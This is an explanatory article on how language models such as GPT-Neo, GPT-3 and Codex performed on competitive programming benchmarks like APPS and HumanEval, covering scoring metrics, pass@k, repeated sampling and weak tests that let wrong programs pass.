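# AI on competitive programming problems before AlphaCode: the APPS benchmark and Codex

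## Contest problems as a test for AI, and the first APPS results

In competitive programming, which dates from the 1970s, people write computer programs to solve short, self-contained problems under a time limit. The problems are a convenient test for artificial intelligence because a machine can run a submitted program and check its answers without anyone reading the code. In 2021 two papers measured how well language models, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots, could solve such problems. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, collected 10,000 problems and found that their best model solved none of the hardest ones. Later that year OpenAI reported low but non-zero scores on the same problems for Codex, a model it had trained on public code. Both papers came before AlphaCode, the DeepMind system that in 2022 placed around the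 middle of the field in simulated contests.

### What a contest problem asks

Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) describe the usual contest format in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*. Competitors get five to ten problems and about three hours to solve them. Each problem statement is several paragraphs long and includes a story that is usually irrelevant to the task, a description of what the program must compute, the exact input and output format, and one or more example tests (inputs with their correct outputs). Competitors write a complete program, most often in C++ or Python, and submit it to a server, which runs it on hidden tests and reports whether it passed all of them. A program that fails any test counts as an incorrect submission and incurs a penalty.

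Inspect Evals' *APPS*, a documentation page from a UK government library of AI evaluations, includes a fairly easy sample problem. A year is "lucky" if its number has at most one non-zero digit, so 5, 100 and 40,000 are lucky and 12 is not. The program receives the current year, which can be as large as a billion, and must print the number of years until the next lucky year. In the example tests, the answers for 4, 201 and 4000 are 1, 99 and 1000.

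The obvious program steps forward one year at a time until it reaches a lucky one. It is correct, but from year one billion the next lucky year is two billion, and a billion steps take Python a minute or more. Time limits rule out such slow programs. The contest site Codeforces, for example, allows two seconds for the problem that Li and colleagues reprint. A fast program adds one to the first digit, turns every other digit into a zero and subtracts the current year. Hidden tests are meant to catch mistakes such as assuming that the next lucky year has as many digits as the current one. A program with this mistake passes all three example tests but gives the wrong answer for 9,500, because the next lucky year is 10,000.

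### How a language model writes a program

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To generate text, software repeatedly picks a token, appends it and runs the model again. Since code is text, a researcher can put a problem statement in the prompt and have the model generate a program. This process doesn't run the program or try it on the example tests unless someone adds a step to do so.

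Developers first pretrain a model, which means training it on a very large body of general text. They can then fine-tune it by training it further on examples of a specific task. For contest problems, each example is a problem statement followed by a solution that a person wrote. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the solution more probable given the statement. Researchers who don't have access to the parameters can't fine-tune the model, but they can still use few-shot prompting, which leaves the parameters unchanged and puts a few worked examples in the prompt before the real question.

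Before 2021, most research on code generation used narrower tasks. Kulal and colleagues (2019) had models translate pseudocode into C++ line by line. Iyer and colleagues (2018) had models write Java from comments averaging 14.7 words and scored the output with BLEU, a machine translation metric that measures overlap in wording. When Liu and colleagues (2020) tried generating programs from longer requirements, their models failed every test on all 300 problems.

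### Building APPS

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a benchmark closer to the way people test human programmers, with tasks written in ordinary prose and grades that depend only on what the program does. They named it the Automated Programming Progress Standard, or APPS. From late 2020 to early 2021 they scraped problems from sites where programmers share them, including Codewars, AtCoder, Kattis and Codeforces, then spent six months cleaning the collection. They dropped problems that depended on a picture or lacked tests or solutions, and removed near-duplicates by comparing the vocabulary of the statements. This left 10,000 problems with 131,777 tests and 232,421 solutions by human programmers. The average statement is 293 words long, about twenty times the length of the comments in the Java dataset.

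The team put 5,000 problems in the training set and 5,000 in the test set, and arranged the split so that the test set got more of the test cases. Problems in the test set have an average of 21.2 test cases each, and together they account for about four-fifths of all the test cases in APPS.

Answers come in two formats. In the call-based format, the problem supplies starter code, usually the first line of a function, and the model must complete the function so that it returns the answer. The model has to copy the starter code into its output, which the fine-tuned models did without difficulty. In the standard input format, there is usually no starter code, and the model must write a whole program that reads its input and prints its output, as in a real contest. OpenAI's Codex paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), notes that most of the test problems use the standard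 input format.

Each site rates difficulty on its own scale, and the team mapped these scales onto three tiers. Introductory problems, such as checking whether a string is a palindrome, can be solved by most programmers with a year or two of experience without a complicated algorithm. Interview problems are at the level of a difficult technical interview, and may involve trees or graphs or require changes to a standard algorithm. Competition problems are at the level of the most advanced school and university contests, such as the USA Computing Olympiad and the International Olympiad in Informatics. The cut-offs for Kattis problems, and the number of problems from all sites together, are as follows.

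| Tier | Kattis difficulty | Training problems | Test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | below 3 | 2,639 | 1,000 |
| Interview | 3 to 5 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Competition | above 5 | 361 | 1,000 |

The competition tier of APPS spans a wide range of difficulty. On its problem list, Kattis labels Contact Tracing, with a score of 5.1, as medium and Counting Trees, at 5.7, as hard. Both are above the APPS cut-off for the competition tier, as is Crusaders of the Lost Mark, at 8.5. The tiers also differ in size. Interview problems make up 60% of the test set, so they dominate any overall average, and a model fine-tuned on APPS has only 361 competition problems to learn from.

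### Strict accuracy and test case average

Hendrycks and colleagues scored each model in two ways, and confusion between the two accounts for a good deal of the misreading of their results. Let N be the number of test problems. Problem i comes with T_i tests, and the model writes one program for it. The result r_ij is 1 if that program gives the correct output on test j, and 0 if it does not. The formula for the test case average is then

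$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{j=1}^{T_i} r_{ij}$$

In words: take the share of tests that the program passes on each problem, then average those shares over the problems. Strict accuracy replaces the inner average with a product:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{T_i} r_{ij}$$

One failed test makes the product zero, so a problem counts only if the program passes everything. This is the contest rule.

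Suppose a model writes programs for three problems, and they pass 3 of 4 tests (75%), 5 of 10 (50%) and 2 of 5 (40%). Its test case average is 55%, but its strict accuracy is zero because none of the programs passes every test. A second model that solves the first problem and fails every test on the other two has a test case average of only 33%, even though it solved one more problem than the first model.

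Partial scores are easy to come by. On a problem whose answer is always "YES" or "NO", a program that prints "NO" and ignores its input will pass roughly half the tests if the answers are balanced. Hendrycks and colleagues included the test case average for a sensible reason: with strict accuracy so close to zero, it might hide real differences between models. That makes it a tool for comparing weak models, and a poor estimate of how many problems any of them can solve. (Strict accuracy can itself be too generous, because a wrong program sometimes passes every available test.)

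### The experiment

Hendrycks and colleagues tested four models. Two were versions of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, with 0.1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-2 had learned from ordinary prose, so they first trained both versions further on 30 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub, the main site for sharing code. To keep contest solutions out of the training data, they excluded repositories whose details matched words such as "codeforces", "leetcode" or "interview". The third was GPT-Neo, which has 2.7 billion parameters and a design similar to GPT-3's. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, had trained it on the Pile, a public collection of text that includes code from GitHub, and had released its parameters for anyone to download. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned these three models on the APPS training problems, going through the set ten times.

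The last model was GPT-3, thought to have 175 billion parameters. OpenAI had not released them, so the team could not fine-tune the model in the same way and used few-shot prompting instead. Each prompt contained instructions and two example questions in the relevant answer format, with the shortest correct solution to each. A run over all 5,000 test problems cost about $500.

Every model wrote one program per problem. The researchers also ran a more lenient version, in which a model wrote five programs per problem and only the best counted. Strict accuracy, in per cent, was as follows.

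| Model | Introductory | Interview | Competition | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 0.1B, fine-tuned | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, fine-tuned | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B, fine-tuned | 3.90 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 1.12 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B, best of five | 5.50 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 1.58 |
| GPT-3 175B, two worked examples | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

GPT-Neo solved 56 of 5,000 problems with one attempt each: 39 introductory, 17 interview and no competition problems. With five attempts per problem it solved 79, again with none from the competition tier. Its single-attempt programs for competition problems were all wrong, but they passed an average of 6.54% of each problem's test cases.

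The score of zero puts a ceiling of a few tenths of a per cent on these models' true solve rate, but it doesn't establish that they could never solve a competition problem. A model with a 0.3% chance of solving each problem would still fail all 1,000 about one time in twenty. At 0.02%, the rate OpenAI later reported for a single attempt by Codex, a model would usually solve none.

### The "approximately 20%" in the abstract

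In the abstract of the NeurIPS version of their paper, Hendrycks and colleagues write that models such as GPT-Neo pass "approximately 20% of the test cases" on introductory problems. This figure is the average share of test cases that GPT-Neo passed per problem, counting the best of five attempts. With one attempt, the average is 14.68%, the source of the "approximately 15%" in an earlier version of the abstract. GPT-Neo's strict accuracy, the share of introductory problems on which it passed every test case, was 5.50% with five attempts and 3.90% with one.

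The best-of-five setting is also more lenient than it may sound, because picking the best program requires running all five on the tests used for grading. To do the same, a human competitor would need to make five submissions and take the penalties for the wrong ones.

VentureBeat, a technology news site, also mixed up the two metrics, reporting that GPT-Neo attained "10.15% accuracy (excluding edge cases)" and 1.12% strict accuracy. The 10.15% is the test case average over all three tiers, and it includes edge cases. It counts every test passed, even by programs that fail other tests.

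### What the models got right and wrong

Some of the successes were real but simple programs. Asked to count how many substrings of a number are even, the larger GPT-2 model wrote a double loop that tries every substring, and it passed all 18 tests. On a harder counting problem, it wrote a page of modular arithmetic with factorials and inverses that looked like something an experienced competitor might write, but it failed every test.

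GPT-3 solved three of the 5,000 problems. Two were introductory tasks that required little more than translation, such as writing a given algebraic expression as code. The third was an interview problem about a game in which two players, Mahmoud and Ehab, take turns subtracting a positive whole number from n, never going below zero. Mahmoud moves first and must subtract even numbers, Ehab must subtract odd ones, and whoever cannot move loses. If n is even, Mahmoud subtracts all of it and wins. If n is odd, Mahmoud either cannot move, because n is 1, or leaves an odd number, which Ehab subtracts whole to win. The correct program only needs to check whether n is even, and GPT-3 wrote exactly that in four lines of logic. Hendrycks and colleagues were wary of crediting it with the reasoning, because it might have seen the solution in training or made a lucky guess. The problem statement's repeated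 use of "even" and "odd" makes such a guess easier.

About 59% of GPT-3's programs for introductory problems contained syntax errors, compared with about 3% of GPT-Neo's. These errors, such as bad indentation or an unclosed bracket, stop Python from running the program. Fine-tuning probably explains most of the gap, since even the smallest GPT-2 model, with about a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, made fewer syntax errors. Hendrycks and colleagues describe syntax errors as falling exponentially with fine-tuning and larger models, and they suggest that separate tools for repairing broken code may become unnecessary. Although roughly 97% of GPT-Neo's introductory programs were valid Python, only 3.9% were correct.

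### Why BLEU ranked the models wrongly

Because every problem had tests, the team could check how well BLEU, an older measure of text overlap, tracked correctness. They computed each generated program's BLEU score against every human solution to the problem and kept the highest. The smallest GPT-2 model scored 26.8 on introductory problems, 29.7 on interview problems and 30.2 on competition problems. GPT-Neo scored 27.1, 29.1 and 29.3.

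Both sets of BLEU scores rise with difficulty, while the share of problems solved falls to zero. When the tiers are weighted by size, the small GPT-2 model averages about 29.2 and GPT-Neo about 28.7, although GPT-Neo solved nearly three times as many problems. This is probably because BLEU rewards runs of words that also occur in a reference text, and contest programs share a lot of stock code, such as lines that read the input, standard imports, and the same large prime for modular arithmetic. A model can reproduce all of that without knowing how to solve the problem. Li and colleagues also observe that changing a single character can completely alter what a program does, and such a change barely affects the BLEU score. Earlier results that rely on BLEU alone are therefore weak evidence about whether the programs worked.

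### Model size and fine-tuning

GPT-3 was about 65 times the size of GPT-Neo but solved only 3 problems, while GPT-Neo solved 56. GPT-Neo had been fine-tuned on thousands of APPS problems with their solutions, whereas GPT-3 had seen only two examples in a prompt, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of fine-tuning. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude only that few-shot GPT-3 is not necessarily better than much smaller fine-tuned models. Results in the Codex paper hint that GPT-3 lacked sufficient training on code. Codex, a GPT model with 12 billion parameters and further training on GitHub code, roughly matched the fine-tuned GPT-Neo without any fine-tuning on APPS.

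The cleanest evidence on the effect of size comes from the two GPT-2 models, which share a design and were trained the same way. The larger one has fifteen times as many parameters and solved 34 problems, against 20 for the smaller. GPT-Neo, which is less than twice the size of the larger GPT-2, brought a bigger gain, solving 56. Hendrycks and colleagues read this as a sign that either improvement speeds up with size or GPT-Neo has a better architecture, but their data are consistent with both. GPT-Neo was also pretrained on different text, which could explain the gain too. The gain was confined to easy problems. GPT-Neo solved 39 introductory problems against 13 for the larger GPT-2, but 17 interview problems against 21, a difference too small to mean much.

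Hendrycks and colleagues published the dataset with their training and evaluation code, and released the parameters of the fine-tuned GPT-Neo and the larger GPT-2 model. Anyone with suitable hardware could therefore check these numbers by running the same models on the same problems.

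## Codex: HumanEval and repeated sampling on APPS

OpenAI built Codex after noticing that GPT-3 could write simple Python functions from a description without specific training. The company expected a model specialised for code to do much better. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* reports two main tests of Codex, one on short functions that OpenAI's researchers wrote and one on APPS. In both, Codex's score depended heavily on how many programs it could write per problem.

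### Training on public code

In May 2020 OpenAI collected Python files from 54 million public repositories on GitHub. It kept 179 GB of unique files, each smaller than 1 MB, and then dropped those that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits. That left 159 GB. The team trained GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters on this code, each for 100 billion tokens. Because Python programs are full of indentation, the team added tokens that stand for runs of spaces, which cut the number of tokens needed to represent code by about 30%.

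The Codex models started from GPT models already trained on ordinary text. OpenAI had hoped that this earlier training would help them follow task descriptions in English, but they trained faster without performing better than models trained on code from scratch. OpenAI suggests that the code dataset may have been large enough to make the earlier training redundant.

The name Codex covers several systems. The scores below, up to the section on puzzles, belong to the research models and don't measure how well the related products worked. GitHub Copilot, an autocomplete tool for programmers, ran on a separate production version descended from the research models. The Codex models that OpenAI offered to outside developers also descended from them. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) dates Copilot's first preview to June 2021 and also lists a 2025 OpenAI coding agent called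 Codex.

### HumanEval

OpenAI's HumanEval benchmark has 164 tasks. Each one gives the model the first line of a Python function and a docstring describing what the function should do, often with an example or two. The model writes the rest of the function, which must pass all of the task's tests. There are 7.7 tests per task on average.

OpenAI's researchers wrote the HumanEval tasks by hand because Codex had trained on a large fraction of GitHub, where people post solutions to many kinds of published exercises. For example, more than ten public repositories held solutions to Codeforces problems.

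The tasks vary widely in difficulty. One asks for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, and a single program from the 12-billion-parameter Codex had a 90% chance of passing. The chance was 17% for a task that asks for the sum of the odd numbers at even positions in a list. In a third task, the prompt includes a function that scrambles a string by rotating its letters in groups of three, and the model must write the function that unscrambles it. Codex had about a 0.5% chance of passing that one.

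All three docstrings more or less state what the code has to do. For comparison, the program in Backspace, a medium-difficulty Codeforces problem that Li and colleagues reprint, receives two strings, s and t. Someone types s letter by letter but may press backspace in place of any letter, which deletes the last letter still on the screen. The program must determine whether they can end up with t.

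Pressing backspace in place of a letter skips that letter and also removes the one before it, so typing s = "ababa" cannot produce "bb". The solution compares the two strings from their ends. If the last letters match, it moves one step left in both; if they don't, it skips two letters of s. There is no hint in the problem statement that working backwards will help, and the strings can be 100,000 letters long, so trying every combination of key presses is infeasible. Contest problems are also longer than HumanEval's: Li and colleagues give median lengths of 1,628 characters for the descriptions in their contest dataset and 396 for those in HumanEval, with solutions of 606 and 148.5 characters.

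### Estimating pass@k

OpenAI scored the models with pass@k, the expected share of problems for which at least one of k sampled programs passes every test. The simplest way to measure it is to generate k programs per problem and count the problems with a success. That gives a noisy result, since another k programs might turn out differently. OpenAI instead generated a larger number n of programs per problem (200 on HumanEval), counted the c correct ones, and computed

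$$\text{pass@}k = \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{\text{problems}}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose k programs from n, and the numerator is the number of ways to choose k that are all wrong. The fraction is therefore the share of k-program sets that have no correct program, and subtracting it from 1 gives the share that have at least one.

The formula is right on average. If each program has a chance p of being correct, the true chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The programs are independent, so any set of k programs from the n has a (1 − p)^k chance of being all wrong. The fraction in the formula is the share of sets without a success, so its expected value is also (1 − p)^k, however many programs the model writes.

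If a model writes five programs for a problem and one is correct, four of the ten possible pairs include the correct program, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.40. A shortcut that uses only the observed success rate of 1 in 5 gives 1 − (1 − 0.2)², or 0.36. This is too low because it allows the same program to be drawn twice, and drawing a wrong program again adds no chance of success. The error shrinks as the number of generated programs, n, grows, but it is still visible when n is more than five times k. A laboratory using the shortcut could therefore raise its reported score just by generating more programs.

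### HumanEval scores

| Metric | GPT-Neo 2.7B | GPT-J 6B | Codex 300M | Codex 2.5B | Codex 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 6.41% | 11.62% | 13.17% | 21.36% | 28.81% |
| pass@10 | 11.27% | 15.74% | 20.37% | 35.42% | 46.81% |
| pass@100 | 21.37% | 27.74% | 36.27% | 59.50% | 72.31% |

The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval tasks with one sample and 72.3% with 100 (the abstract of *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* gives 70.2%). GPT-3 solved none with one sample. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters whose training text was about 8% GitHub code, solved 11–12%. A Codex model with a twentieth of GPT-J's parameters did slightly better, so the amount of code in training evidently mattered a lot. According to Michels and colleagues, the best models now score 95% or more on HumanEval, so it no longer separates them.

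Part of the gain from 100 samples depends on temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. A higher temperature makes the programs more varied but each one somewhat less likely to work. The added variety helps when there are many samples, because pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k programs works. For a mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for a hundred.

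OpenAI also fine-tuned Codex on tasks more like those in HumanEval and called the result Codex-S. About 10,000 of the training problems came from contest and interview-preparation websites, whose full test sets are often hidden. The team built tests from the examples in the problem statements and recovered more cases by submitting wrong solutions. About 40,000 more problems came from open-source projects, where the team recorded each function's inputs and outputs while the project's own tests ran. The team then had Codex attempt every problem 100 times and removed those it never solved, as either ambiguous or too hard.

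Codex-S solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one sample per problem and 77.5% with 100. The second figure assumes that someone can run all 100 programs on the grading tests and keep one that passes. When OpenAI instead picked the program that the model gave the highest average probability per token, the score was 44.5%. The model's probabilities therefore helped identify correct programs, but much less than running the code did.

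### The APPS run

OpenAI tested the 12-billion-parameter Codex on APPS without fine-tuning it on the APPS training problems. Most of these problems use the standard input format, but most of Codex's training data took other forms, so the team added one input and output pair from the problem statement to the prompt to show the expected format. The results table labels this "1-shot", although the prompt included no solution. The term usually means a worked example from a different problem, with its solution.

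The team sampled 1,000 programs per problem and gave each program three seconds per test. It reported only strict accuracy, as raw and filtered pass@k. Raw pass@k is calculated from all the samples, and filtered pass@k only from those that pass the three example tests in the problem statement.

| Tier | Raw pass@1 | Raw pass@5 | Raw pass@100 | Raw pass@1000 | Filtered pass@1 | Filtered pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
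| Introductory | 4.14% (4.33%) | 9.65% (10.05%) | 20.20% (21.57%) | 25.02% (27.77%) | 22.78% (25.10%) | 24.52% (27.15%) |
| Interview | 0.14% (0.30%) | 0.51% (1.02%) | 2.04% (3.99%) | 3.70% (7.94%) | 2.64% (5.78%) | 3.23% (7.13%) |
| Competition | 0.02% (0.03%) | 0.09% (0.16%) | 1.05% (1.73%) | 3.23% (5.85%) | 3.04% (5.25%) | 3.08% (5.53%) |

The figures in brackets appear to include programs that gave no wrong answer but ran out of time on at least one test. Including these programs makes little difference on introductory problems, but with 1,000 samples it more than doubles the interview score and raises the competition score from 3.23% to 5.85%. Many of them are probably correct but far too slow, like the year-by-year search for lucky years. Some may have used a good method in a slow language, since Li and colleagues note that certain hard problems can only be solved in faster languages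 such as C++. The bracketed figures may also count some incorrect programs, because a program could have printed a wrong answer on a test it never finished.

### One attempt against a thousand

With one attempt per problem, Codex was not clearly better than the much smaller GPT-Neo that Hendrycks and colleagues had fine-tuned on APPS. It did slightly better on introductory problems (4.14% against 3.90%) but much worse on interview problems, solving about 4 of 3,000 (0.14%) while GPT-Neo solved 17. Even with five attempts per problem, Codex scored slightly lower on interview problems than GPT-Neo did with one.

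The comparison is somewhat unfair to Codex. OpenAI used a temperature of 0.6 for every value of k, and says that a lower one could have improved the single-attempt scores. Hendrycks and colleagues generated GPT-Neo's programs with beam search, which keeps several partial programs at once and favours the most probable. GPT-Neo had also been trained on thousands of problems in the same format. It is unclear how much of the gap each difference explains.

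More attempts changed the picture. On competition problems, Codex's score rose from 0.02% with one sample to 3.23% with 1,000, or about 32 of the 1,000 problems. That is a large relative gain, but it's far smaller than it would have been if every problem had been equally hard for the model. With a 0.02% chance per sample on every problem, the share solved after 1,000 samples would be

$$1-(1-0.0002)^{1000}\approx 0.18$$

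or about 180 problems. The 0.02% is a rounded figure, but even the lowest value that rounds to it, 0.015%, would give 14%.

The explanation is that Codex's chances of success were concentrated on a small number of problems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general mathematics. If a model has a chance p_i of solving problem i with one sample, its chance with k independent samples is 1 − (1 − p_i)^k, and pass@k is the average of these chances over all problems. Pass@1 is therefore the average of the p_i, and how the score grows with k depends on how unevenly the p_i are spread.

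A crude model fits the Codex figures fairly well. It assumes that Codex had about a 0.6% chance per sample of solving each of 32 competition problems and no chance of solving the other 968. The average is still 0.02%, and the predicted scores are 0.10% with five samples, 1.5% with 100 and 3.2% with 1,000. OpenAI measured 0.09%, 1.05% and 3.23%. The prediction for 100 samples is too high, which suggests that the chances also varied among the 32 problems, with a few solved easily and others needing hundreds of attempts.

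The other 968 problems were not necessarily impossible for Codex. A problem with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being solved per sample would still go unsolved after 1,000 samples about 90% of the time. The competition score also tripled between 100 and 1,000 samples, while the introductory score rose by only a quarter, so a larger run would probably have solved more. Schaeffer and colleagues show that how fast scores rise at large sample counts depends on how many problems have a tiny but non-zero chance per sample, and a run of limited size can't measure such small chances.

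### Choosing which program to submit

Raw pass@1000 is lenient in the same way as GPT-Neo's best-of-five scores, but with 1,000 samples instead of five. Li and colleagues treat pass@k as an upper bound on what a system can achieve with k samples. Filtered pass@1 is much closer to contest practice. The system generates many programs, tests them on the public examples, and submits one that passes.

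Filtering samples with the example tests recovered most of the gain from repeated sampling. On competition problems, one filtered submission scored 3.04%, compared with 3.23% when all 1,000 samples counted. It recovered about nine-tenths of the raw pass@1000 score on introductory problems and about seven-tenths on interview problems. A single filtered submission beat 100 unfiltered ones in every tier. Allowing five filtered submissions added little on competition problems, so when Codex had produced a correct program, the example tests usually removed most of the wrong ones.

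Filtering reduces the number of submissions but not the computation, because it still requires generating and running 1,000 programs for each problem, or five million for the whole test set. In the filtered pass@1 results, Codex solved a larger share of the competition problems (3.04%) than of the interview problems (2.64%), which are supposed to be easier. One possible reason is weak tests that accept wrong programs.

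### Longer instructions

An experiment with chained instructions shows how quickly the number of samples needed can grow. OpenAI wrote 13 simple string operations, such as converting a string to lowercase, removing every third character or reversing the order of the words. It then joined several of them into one docstring and had Codex write the function. Each operation takes about one line of Python, and combining them only requires carrying out the steps in order.

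Each additional operation in a chain cut Codex's pass rate by a factor of roughly two to three. Five extra operations would make success between 32 and 243 times less likely and raise the average number of samples needed for one correct program by the same factor. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* points out that a human programmer who can chain two such operations should be able to chain ten. Codex also made mistakes in matching instructions to variables. When told to add 3 to y, subtract 4 from both x and w, and return the product of all four numbers, it left w unchanged and returned the wrong product.

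These tasks are artificial, so the factor of two to three doesn't carry over directly to contest problems. But contest statements are long and contain many conditions that a program must satisfy. If each condition cuts the chance of a correct program by a similar factor, a thousandfold increase in sampling makes up for only six to ten additional conditions.

### Python Programming Puzzles

Sampling looked far more powerful on Python Programming Puzzles (P3), a set of 397 problems that Schuster, Kalyan and colleagues (2021) published in *Programming Puzzles*. Each puzzle is a short function that checks an answer, and the solver must find an input that makes it return True. In a trivial one, the solver must find a string that, when reversed and joined to "world", gives "Hello world". Others require finding the moves that solve the Tower of Hanoi or a factor of a very large number, and a handful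 represent open problems in mathematics.

The team used the Codex models available through OpenAI's paid service. The larger model's best prompt included five solved puzzles with English descriptions. With that prompt, it solved 18.3% of the problems with one try, 48.7% with 10, 69.1% with 100 and 79.8% with 1,000. Without the descriptions, it solved 11.2% with one try and 75.3% with 1,000.

Puzzles suit repeated sampling because the solver has the checker, so it can run every attempt, discard the failures and submit a correct answer. In a contest, the solver can filter attempts with the example tests, but this is less reliable because a program that passes them may still fail the hidden tests. The puzzles were also much easier for Codex than APPS problems, and 164 of the 397 were based on HumanEval. Codex solved 39 of the 47 puzzles drawn from Codeforces within 1,000 tries, but this is weak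 evidence of its ability in real contests. In most of the experiments, including this one, a program only had to produce a valid answer for a single input, whereas a contest program must handle all of the judges' inputs.

Codex's success rate varied between puzzles here too. If it had had an 18.3% chance on every puzzle, ten tries would have solved 87% of them instead of 48.7%. Schuster and colleagues describe the improvement with more tries as logarithmic, meaning that each gain of the same size takes several times as many attempts as the last.

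They also gave 30 of the puzzles to 21 employees of a large software company, with six minutes for each puzzle. Participants with less than three years of Python experience solved 22.9 on average, and the more experienced ones solved 26.2. Codex needed about 1,000 tries per puzzle to match the less experienced group. Puzzles that took people longer also tended to take Codex more tries, with a rank correlation of 0.56. Even with 1,000 tries per puzzle and the best prompt, Codex solved only one of the six puzzles taken from the International Mathematical Olympiad, one of the five about chess and none of the three about Conway's Game of Life.

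## Checks on the scores: weak tests, memorised solutions and new problems

The APPS scores of GPT-Neo and Codex could be too high because a wrong program can pass every available test (a false positive) or because a model may have seen a problem's solution in training. Researchers have checked for both, and in August 2021 programmers also tried Codex on newly written tasks, whose solutions were less likely to be in its training data.

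### Two ways to count false positives

Published false positive rates for APPS range from under 1% to 60%, largely because the researchers divided by different things.

Hendrycks and colleagues worried about problems with very few tests. In the APPS test set, 890 problems have only two tests and 765 have three, which together make up about a third of the set. A program could pass two tests by luck if the answer is just "YES" or "NO". The team therefore read every GPT-Neo program that had passed a problem with two or three tests. They found that 8 of the 12 passing programs were wrong on two-test problems, compared with 1 of 6 on three-test problems.

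The APPS paper divides the 8 wrong solutions that passed by the 886 two-test problems that GPT-Neo had not really solved, which gives 0.9%. For three-test problems, the rate is 1 in 760, or 0.1%. These rates are the share of failures that passed the tests, and they are low mainly because GPT-Neo rarely passed anything. To interpret the scores, readers need the share of passes that were wrong, which was 67% on two-test problems and 17% on three-test problems.

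GPT-Neo passed only 56 of the 5,000 problems with one attempt each, so nine wrong passes could noticeably affect its score. If all 18 checked programs came from that run, removing the nine wrong ones would lower its strict accuracy from 1.12% to 0.94%, and the other 38 would remain unchecked.

Li and colleagues at DeepMind measured the share of passing programs that were wrong. For each dataset, they randomly picked 50 problems that their 1-billion-parameter model had solved and read one passing program for each. They did the same for CodeContests, their own collection of contest problems, before and after adding tests.

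| Dataset | Samples per problem | Average tests per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 10,000 | 20.99 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 200 | 7.77 | 30% | not measured |
| CodeContests, original tests | 1,000,000 | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, added tests | 1,000,000 | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

These rates are rough because they come from only 50 programs per dataset. The true rate for APPS could plausibly be between 46% and 72%. Still, the two teams' findings agree much more closely than their headline rates do. When either team read programs that had passed on a thinly tested problem or a random APPS problem, it found that a large share were wrong.

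### More samples, more lucky passes

Repeated sampling makes false positives more likely. Suppose that a model can't solve a certain problem, but each of its wrong programs has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the tests by luck. A single attempt will almost always fail. With 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one lucky pass is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 0.63$$

and with 10,000 it is close to certain. The problem then counts as solved. Li and colleagues also note that drawing fewer samples tends to lower the false positive rate.

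This matters most for Codex's score of 3.23% on competition problems, which took 1,000 samples per problem. If 60% of those passes were wrong, the true score would be about 1.3%, or 13 problems instead of 32. This is only an illustration, because Li and colleagues audited a different model on a different split of APPS, across all difficulties, with ten times as many samples. Codex's rate of wrong passes might be lower, because it had fewer chances to pass the tests with a wrong program, or higher, because it was not fine-tuned on APPS and probably found fewer correct solutions.

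### Why Codex did better on harder problems

Weak tests could also explain why Codex, with one filtered submission per problem, did better on competition problems (3.04%) than on interview problems (2.64%). Hendrycks and colleagues say that the two-test problems come mainly from Kattis, and that they put them in the test set because they were short of competition problems. Many of these problems are therefore probably in the competition tier. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *CodeContests+* that contest sites generally don't release their hidden tests. This suggests that, for some Kattis problems, the tests in APPS may be only the examples printed in the statement. If so, the filter and the grader would use the same tests, and every program that passed the filter would count as correct.

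Some of the numbers fit. Filtering lost much less of the raw pass@1000 score on competition problems than on interview problems.

Other results don't fit the idea that weak tests raised the competition scores. GPT-Neo passed no competition problems even with five attempts, so all of its known false positives were on easier problems, and the competition problems with two tests can't be very easy to pass by luck. DeepMind's model scored higher on competition than on interview problems without filtering, but lower in all three of its filtered runs, which is the opposite of what shared tests would produce. Time limits also affect the order. If programs that failed only by running out of time count as passes, Codex's results in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* return to the usual order, with 5.78% on interview problems and 5.25% on competition problems.

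Weak tests may still explain part of the result, and time limits also explain part of it. Separating the two would require comparing Codex's passes on problems with few tests and problems with many, but OpenAI's results table gives only a total for each tier.

### Later work on contest tests

DeepMind generated extra tests for CodeContests by mutation, making small random changes to existing inputs, such as increasing a number or swapping two letters. It then ran 30 correct solutions on each new input and kept the input as a test if all 30 gave the same output. DeepMind also dropped problems with fewer than five hidden or generated tests, and problems whose tests all had the same answer.

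Wang and colleagues found two weaknesses in this method. Random changes seldom produce the awkward cases that expose a subtle mistake, so wrong programs still pass. The changes can also produce inputs that break the rules of the problem. For example, if the rules say a network has no loops, a mutated input may contain one, and a correct program that relies on the rule may fail. This can happen even when 30 solutions agree.

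The team had one language model write a program to generate tests for each problem, and another write a program to check that the inputs obeyed the problem's rules. They compared the old and new tests on 1.72 million human submissions already labelled right or wrong. At the same accuracy thresholds, about twice as many problems had usable tests as in the original CodeContests.

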